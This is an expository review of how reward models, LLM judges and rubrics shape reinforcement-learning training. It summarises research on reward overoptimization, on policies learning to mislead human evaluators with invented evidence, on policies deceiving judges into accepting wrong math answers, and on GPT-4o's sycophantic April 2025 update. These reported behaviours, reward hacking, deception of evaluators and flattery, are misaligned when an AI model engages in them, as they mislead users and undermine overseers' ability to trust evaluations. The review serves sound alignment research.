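In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. They measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt.

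Suppose a language model is equally likely to produce any of four answers, A, B, C and D, listed from best to worst. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. It ranks all six pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.000125. Another scores them 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, reversing B and C, but the variance of its scores is about 0.097, or 775 times as large. Training with the second reward model pushes the language model much more strongly toward answers like A.

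Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the example, this minimum is about nine times as long for the perfectly accurate model. They also prove that the same reward model can train one policy well and another very slowly, because the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to give. For example, a judge that only distinguishes essays with evidence from essays without it gives no training signal to a policy that always includes evidence.

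To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several rewards. They treated a high-quality reward model's scores as the truth, so all the results are relative to those scores. The table compares four of the rewards, rescaled to a common range.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
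| Model trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Model trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| The truth itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The truth with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy learned significantly more slowly from the squeezed version of the true reward than from the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Longer training reversed this, because with an imperfect reward model the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. A test on the standard dataset would have ranked the first two models in the wrong order. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own answers trained the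 policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The negative sign means little because the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance alone can be as misleading as accuracy alone. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own reward the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise with it.

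The theorem probably matters less for GRPO, which divides each score by the standard deviation of its group. For the four answers above, this would enlarge the small differences between their scores (0.49 to 0.52) to a normal size. But it would also enlarge any noise in the scores, and it can't separate scores that are exactly equal.

### Ties within a group

Equal scores are common when a judge answers only true or false. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check an answer against a list of medical or scientific criteria, with the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. GRPO compared a group of eight answers to each question. In the standard setup, 26% to 38% of the pairs within a group had identical rewards. In 3% to 8% of groups, all eight rewards were identical, so those groups gave the policy no training signal.

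For example, a group of eight answers might receive six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +0.47 for each 0.8, −0.28 for the 0.6 and −2.56 for the 0. The policy gets a clear signal about what to avoid, but if one of the six top-scoring answers is much better than the other five, their equal rewards don't teach the policy to prefer it.

Asking the judge to grade each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of giving a true-or-false verdict, reduced ties in every setting. With the more capable of two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, policies trained on grades did better in seven of eight comparisons, by about one percentage point on average. With the other judge, a small model with 3 billion parameters, they did better in only three of eight. Yet GPT-OSS-20B's grades were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts when Zhang and colleagues compared both with the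 judgments of three stronger models. They conclude that a judge's quality doesn't always match its usefulness in training.

That conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Accuracy was measured differently for the two formats. A true-or-false verdict was either right or wrong, while a grade of 7 lost a little accuracy if the other models averaged 8. Several of the gains are also smaller than the variation between repeated runs. GPT-OSS-120B, which scored the trained policies, comes from the same family as the better judge, so its scores may reflect preferences that the two models share.

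Some of their other results suggest that ties are a poor predictor too. When GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without written critiques, 69% of pairs in one medical setting had equal rewards, up from 35% with critiques, and 39% of groups gave the policy no training signal. The trained policy still scored just as well on both medical tests. In other settings, having the small judge give its verdict before its critique produced more ties but usually a better policy, perhaps because a weak judge's faulty critique can lead it to a faulty verdict. Greater accuracy may have mattered more than finer distinctions here, since this order also gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings.

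A developer can't reliably pick the best evaluator for training from any single number measured in advance. A benchmark can rule out inaccurate evaluators, and counting ties on the policy's own answers can rule out those that too often give different answers the same score. The safest way to choose among the rest is to do a short training run with each one, then have the resulting policies scored by an evaluator that wasn't used in the training and preferably doesn't make the same mistakes as the candidates.

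## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a fallible evaluator?

A short training run can show which evaluator works better at first, but some of an evaluator's errors do harm only once a policy has trained long enough to exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens over a longer run. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold model to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices. They optimized a policy for a proxy's scores and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers had improved.

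The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model.

To measure how far optimization had moved the policy, Gao and colleagues averaged log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over its answers, which is the quantity that the drift penalty in RLHF charges for. They called the square root of this average d. The gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

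best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the size of the early gain, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If optimization continues, the gold score falls back to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning, even though the proxy score is then higher than ever.

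Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### What delays the decline

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

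The drift penalty was less useful. At a given distance from the starting model, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Choosing when to stop also requires correct labels, as in the weak-to-strong experiments.

Developers can also collect new labels during training and fit a new reward model to the policy's current answers. If a run of total distance d consists of k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the total gain is

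k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of the fresh labels. At the distance where a single reward model would give its best result, the gain without fresh labels is βd. Replacing the reward model once, halfway through, would raise that gain by 69%, since log 2 is 0.69. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage.

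### Why noise alone can't cause it

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy is expected to score 1 point above the mean on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the expected gold score.

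Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to correlations that hold in the reward model's training data but not outside it. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model learns to favor length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, even after the extra length stops improving them.

In this experiment the gold model was right by definition, so the only possible errors were the proxy's disagreements with it. Real evaluators also make mistakes, and Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that the experiment leaves these mistakes out.

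### People who accept more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the errors that survive training also get past real people. They chose two tasks with known answers:

- **Questions about long texts.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had the passage and three minutes.
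- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

The policies were 7-billion-parameter models. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model based on human judgments of the same task, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

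The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions for each task, from before and after the training, without knowing which model had produced them.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
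| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after the training, but the models had barely become more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Between 71% and 90% of them judged the trained models' answers less accurately, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. A lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because the programming evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

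The evaluators' written reasons help explain why they were fooled. After training, the model contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, although it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

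In the programming experiment, what the policy learned from the training reward also satisfied the human evaluators. The reward required only passing two easy tests, but the evaluators wrote different tests, which the policy had never seen.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers. Their accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose far less than under the flawed reward. This control shows that the flawed reward caused most of the original increase, and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make wrong answers more convincing.

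The study provides less evidence about evaluators with enough time. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators could not have read it all in their three minutes. Even before the training, they were wrong on more than 40% of the questions. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so people can do this task given enough time. Wen and colleagues did not test more capable evaluators. An expert without a time limit would probably miss fewer errors, but most of the judgments used in training come from people with little time.

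Checking the model's internal activity did not help either. In earlier research, this method detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, with an AUC of 0.993. On errors that arose from ordinary RLHF, it was hardly better than guessing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

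The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as those to the model's memory and to how recent its data was, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Two changes to training can together make a model more likely to flatter, even if neither would do so alone. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.5 points more than a flattering one, and each change gives the flattering answer an extra 0.3 points. With either change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.2, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, so reinforcement learning makes flattery more likely.

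OpenAI did not catch the problem in its checks before the release. The new model did well on automated tests, but none measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, which was whether users liked an answer when they read it. If people enjoy flattery, it will raise both the reward and the trial results. The expert testers judged the model by how it ought to behave, which let them notice a problem that did not show up in the users' ratings. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user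 can tell right away whether an answer is pleasant, but may not learn for weeks whether it was good advice.

This account comes from OpenAI and contains no measurements. The company also changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so the thumbs data may have been only a small part of the cause. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even when user trials look good.

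### Judges that score alike but train different policies

An LLM judge can read a long passage in seconds and doesn't get tired, but a policy can still learn to exploit its errors. Liu and colleagues repeated Gao's design with language models as judges. Their gold standard, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, graded about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those grades. Some of these judges gave only a grade, while others reasoned first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades, and then with reinforcement learning.

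Before this training, nearly all the judges agreed more with the gold judge when they used reasoning. Afterward, reasoning made much less difference. Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares several judges by their agreement with the gold judge. Like kappa, the measure corrects for chance, but it counts close grades as partial agreement.

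| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, grade only | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, grade only, with written criteria | 0.897 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | High |

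All these judges eventually gave the policies very high scores, but a judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict how highly the gold judge scored the policies it trained. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only grades, yet the gold judge scored its policies far higher. With the grade-only judges, the gold judge's scores rose and then fell, as in Gao's experiment. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a drift penalty prevented it.

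Judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per answer allowed more reward hacking than judges that wrote about 200. Policies trained with either kind of judge scored lower, on average, than policies trained with judges that wrote nearly 1,000.

The gold judge's scores were not reliable enough for these results to favor reasoning judges. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of a policy trained with a reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of serving the user. Giving the gold judge stricter instructions did not solve the problem. The policy's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, which suggests much of the late improvement came from this deception.

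The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter policy above Gemini 2.5. The effect was much weaker on the benchmark's other prompts, and the two other policies scored lower on the benchmark.

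A likely explanation is that the grade-only judges had weaknesses that the gold judge did not share, so when policies exploited those weaknesses, the gold judge gave them lower scores. A judge that had learned the gold judge's reasoning copied it more closely, so policies could exploit it only through errors that the gold judge also made. If this is right, making a judge more like a fallible gold standard replaces visible reward hacking with hacking that the gold standard can't detect. Testing a trained policy with a second judge is still worthwhile, but it isn't enough, since in this case people discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

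### Wrong answers in school mathematics

Problems with known answers make such deception easier to measure. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, while suppressing their step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also convinced judges from other model families, and a strict panel with judges from three families still accepted 55% of them. False positives stayed at zero when the judge had to give its own answer first. This requirement should work less well on harder problems, since the finance study found that a judge's own answer helps only when it is right.

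*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used the same problems to compare judges. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems before training with a judge. Wang used GRPO to train them in 12 pairings with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and had to reply yes or no without reasoning first.

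A 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. At the end, 75 of every 100 answers were wrong, and the judge must have accepted at least 66 of those, even if it also accepted all 25 right ones.

The accepted answers were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted this answer. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first mistake was a wrong approach to the problem in 127 cases and an arithmetic slip in 54.

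Average accuracy on the test problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any stage in any of the 12 pairings. To check whether the training method was at fault, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers only. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), which shows that the method could work and that the judges' errors were holding this policy back. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, and the interval included zero, so the judges may not have caused its failure to improve. The training method alone doesn't explain the smaller policy's decline with the weakest judges, though. Its accuracy fell below 10% with them, but with correct rewards it ended at 32%, close to where it began.

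A developer watching the training might have thought it was working, because in 11 of the 12 pairings the policy's answers became more accurate for a while. Wang checked four of these cases and found that the policy was mostly giving its most likely answer more consistently. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's randomly sampled answers became 13 points more accurate in the first 50 steps, but its most likely answers improved by only 0.4 points.

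### The judge's skill or its distance from the policy?

Wang's main question was why some judges are easier to exploit than others. This might depend only on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, or it might depend on the capability gap, meaning how far the judge is ahead of the policy or behind it. If only the judge's skill matters, a developer can safely keep using a good judge as policies improve, but if the gap matters, every improvement in the policy makes that judge easier to exploit.

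Most experiments can't separate these explanations, because a weaker judge has both less skill and a smaller lead over the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which found that policies exploit weaker judges faster, has this problem. Wang therefore compared pairings in which the less skilled judge had the larger lead.

Wang measured skill by the judge's AUC on the policy's answers before training, and defined the gap as

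gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]

The depth of hacking is the share of the judge's correct rejections that training turns into acceptances:

depth = (FPR after − FPR before) / (1 − FPR before)

For example, the 3-billion-parameter judge at first accepted about 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Later it accepted 86%, so its rejection rate fell by about four fifths, from 73% to 14%. The table shows seven of the pairings.

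| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Gap | Answers accepted | Policy's accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 1.8 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 2.4 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 2.7 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 2.4 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 2.3 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
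| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 1.0 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 1.5 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |

The most informative comparison is between the 3B judge with the smaller policy and the 7B judge with the larger one. The 3B judge had the larger lead over its policy (2.4 against 1.5), yet its rejections had fallen by half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge, and the hacking went about twice as deep. This suggests that the size of the lead is not decisive, as does a second comparison, between the 1.5B judge with the smaller policy and the 3B judge with the larger one.

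Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between a judge's AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to exploit more skilled judges less deeply. The correlation between the gap and the depth was −0.30, and its interval included zero. The results from Gao and colleagues also fit the skill explanation, since their larger policy exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did, although they tried only two sizes.

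But the evidence is far from conclusive. With 12 pairings, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Each pairing had only two to four training runs, and several pairings shared a judge or a policy, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5 also ran the experiments, calculated the statistics and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking the results, but outsiders have not yet replicated them.

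The biggest limitation is that almost all the judges were at least as large as the policy, whereas the gap matters most when the judge is weaker. The one smaller judge had 0.6 billion parameters, compared with the policy's 1.5 billion, but it came from a newer model family and was barely weaker, solving 58.5% of the test problems to the policy's 61%. The policy exploited this judge almost completely, but it did the same to a judge of its own size.

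The two explanations, skill and gap, also overlap, because a judge's skill can depend on which policy it is judging. Wang tested four of the judges on both policies before training, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The 1.5B judge's AUC, for example, was 0.74 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.68 on the larger one's. The better policy's mistakes were evidently harder to spot. So even if a judge's AUC is what matters, it may fall as policies improve, and a developer would have to measure it again for each new policy, using answers reliably marked as right or wrong.

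A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a judge will stay reliable during training either. The 7B Qwen judge had the highest AUC in the study, but by the later stages of training it accepted about half of the wrong answers. Judges of similar size from different families also varied widely, with depths from 0.37 to 0.85. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a policy with 8 billion parameters learned to deceive a much larger judge, with 120 billion.

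## Can expert judgment be written down as a rubric?

In the experiments on judge hacking, no expert told the judge what to look for. An expert can't grade every answer in a long training run, but she can write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and a cheap language model can then check thousands of answers against it. Physicians wrote such rubrics for HealthBench to test models, and researchers have since used rubrics to score answers for reward in training.

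### From criteria to a score

The usual score is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight:

score = Σ w·c / Σ w

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as matching the known answer.

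One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man whose blood is far too acidic should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but correcting too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first. Suppose a model calculates the 780 correctly, explains why treatment should start with a partial correction, and then recommends 500 mEq. The table shows this answer's scores on five criteria shortened from the published rubric, with the second also made vaguer.

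| Criterion | Weight | In truth | Verdict of a judge without medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends a safe dose for the first four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | met | met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 | met | met |
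| **Score** | 20 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The judge can't tell what dose is safe, and 500 looks cautious next to 780. The original rubric's second criterion gives the dose as about 150 mEq, so the judge only has to look for that number. The expert's knowledge has to be written into the rubric, as it was into the expert reference answers in the finance study. Gunjal and colleagues therefore want every criterion to be checkable without knowledge of the field.

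Even if the judge scores every criterion correctly, the rubric's weights can favor the worse answer. A terse answer that applies the formula to the patient's values and recommends 150 mEq, but skips the explanation and the steps, scores 13/20, or 0.65. The answer with the unsafe dose scores 0.75, so training would favor the unsafe answer. A developer could give zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion, or show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall grade, so that the judge can let the unsafe dose decide the grade. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall with a single grade, but a single grade doesn't show which criteria lowered an answer's score.

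### The work of writing criteria

For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. The tasks resemble what they might ask of a junior colleague, such as an investment memo on how a vaccination fund raised money on the capital markets. The professional who wrote each task also wrote about 15 to 60 criteria for it, justified each one, weighted it from 1 to 4, and graded reports by three models. This took 10 to 20 hours a task, or 800 to 1,600 hours in all, and the professionals were not allowed to use language models.

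Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of strict reviewing, but it also suggests that professionals often don't write a usable criterion on the first try.

The finished criteria were easy for other experts to apply. When two more people with the same expertise regraded 1,127 cases, agreement was 0.91 on a version of kappa for several graders, compared with roughly 0.36 among HealthBench's physicians. This may be partly because many ProfBench criteria name a particular statement to look for, such as that a breach of a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

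Language models applied the criteria less well. The best of more than 40 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 score of 79.2 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 90.2 in physics but only 68.2 in chemistry, where the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini scored 67.3, so a stronger judge doesn't always help. Applying criteria costs very little, though. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, graded half the dataset for $0.70 and scored 78.7, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $41.

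### Who should write the rubric?

Professionals would need 200,000 hours to write 20,000 rubrics at ten hours each. Gunjal and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o and o3-mini write the criteria from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on the judge's direct grades from 1 to 10. The gain was 7% on the hardest part of GPQA. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

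In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
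| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model given a good answer wrote rubrics that worked as well as the physicians'. The rubrics it wrote without one did no better than showing the judge a reference answer alone. So experts seem to be needed mainly to know the right answer, which a model can then turn into criteria.

This may not hold outside medicine and science. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *JudgmentBench* that reference answers in those fields are unusually clear-cut, whereas lawyers may dispute the reference itself. In the main HealthBench test, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly. The gain on GPQA is more reliable evidence because those questions are multiple choice.

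Models seem to be worse at writing warnings about likely mistakes. Removing these warnings from the model-written rubrics made no difference to the trained policy's score (37.2% either way). Gunjal and colleagues suspect that writing useful warnings requires knowing how answers usually go wrong, which often takes human experience in the field.

### Checklists against reward models

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with direct grades. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead compared them with reward models trained on preferences, for following instructions in general. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests and graded two answers on every item, with help from a short program when one could check the item exactly. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed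 most on at least one item. They then used these pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For comparison, they had two well-regarded reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, choose the preferred answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
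| IFEval (format rules, strict) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed requests) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests, length-controlled) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

Only the checklists caused no loss on any benchmark. Their advantage is clearest on requests with explicit constraints, which convert easily into checklist items. Skywork did better on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. The checklists were also worse than both reward models at predicting preferences on RewardBench, which is more evidence that a good test score doesn't guarantee a good training signal. No domain experts took part, so the study provides little evidence about professional work.

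### Lawyers grading and comparing the same work

Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against preferences with 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. They used 30 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, such as summarising a credit agreement or drafting objections to a subpoena. The lawyers applied rubrics that legal experts had already written for each task.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents meant to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including depth, precision and nuance. On some tasks, a lawyer used the rubric to score one document from each level. On others, the lawyer compared such documents in pairs and chose the better one. This gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. Yang and colleagues then checked how often each method ranked the documents in the intended order.

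| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order, lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Pairs in the intended order, GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| Pairs in the intended order, Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Guessing would put 50% of pairs in the intended order. Ranking three documents took three judgments with either method, which added up to about 6 minutes by comparison and 14 by rubric. Pooling judgments helps comparison far more than rubric scoring because it averages out individual mistakes but can't correct a rubric whose criteria favor the wrong document.

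When Yang and colleagues compared an excellent document with a good one on a single criterion, the two usually got the same points (75.7% of the time). The excellent one got more points in 13.3% of cases and fewer in 11.1%. The documents' total scores still covered a wide range, so the rubrics weren't simply too easy.

Length explains much of the comparisons' success. The document of higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after Claude had rewritten the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one. They had originally preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time, and now preferred it only 43.7% of the time. If being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, then

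before = 50 + Q + L and after = 50 + Q − L

where L is the effect of length in percentage points and Q is the effect of everything else. This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original advantage over guessing goes with length. With length balanced, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent document about 57% of the time. That isn't much above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

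Length isn't necessarily a bias here, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten documents may have improved in substance as they grew. But the lawyers worked quickly. In half the original pairs, the documents differed in length by about 600 words or more. Most people need over two minutes to read 600 words, longer than the median comparison took. In GDPval, professionals spent over an hour on each comparison. So the low cost of preferences in Yang's study may partly reflect superficial reading, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

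They did not train models on either signal. For a developer with a fixed amount of lawyers' time, the results favor comparisons over these particular rubrics, if the documents compared are similar in length. A rubric still shows why one document scored higher, and the lawyers could use it as a guide while comparing.

### Learning the criteria from comparisons

If experts find it easier to choose than to explain, a model can try to work out the criteria from their choices. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, did this for long research reports that models write after searching the web. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three of them judging each pair. The researchers then used GRPO to train a model that reads a question and writes a rubric for it:

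1. The model proposes several rubrics for one question.
2. A judge scores both reports with each rubric.
3. A rubric earns +1 if the report that people preferred scores higher, and −1 otherwise. A second judge adds points for a clear and complete rubric, and a badly formatted one loses a point.

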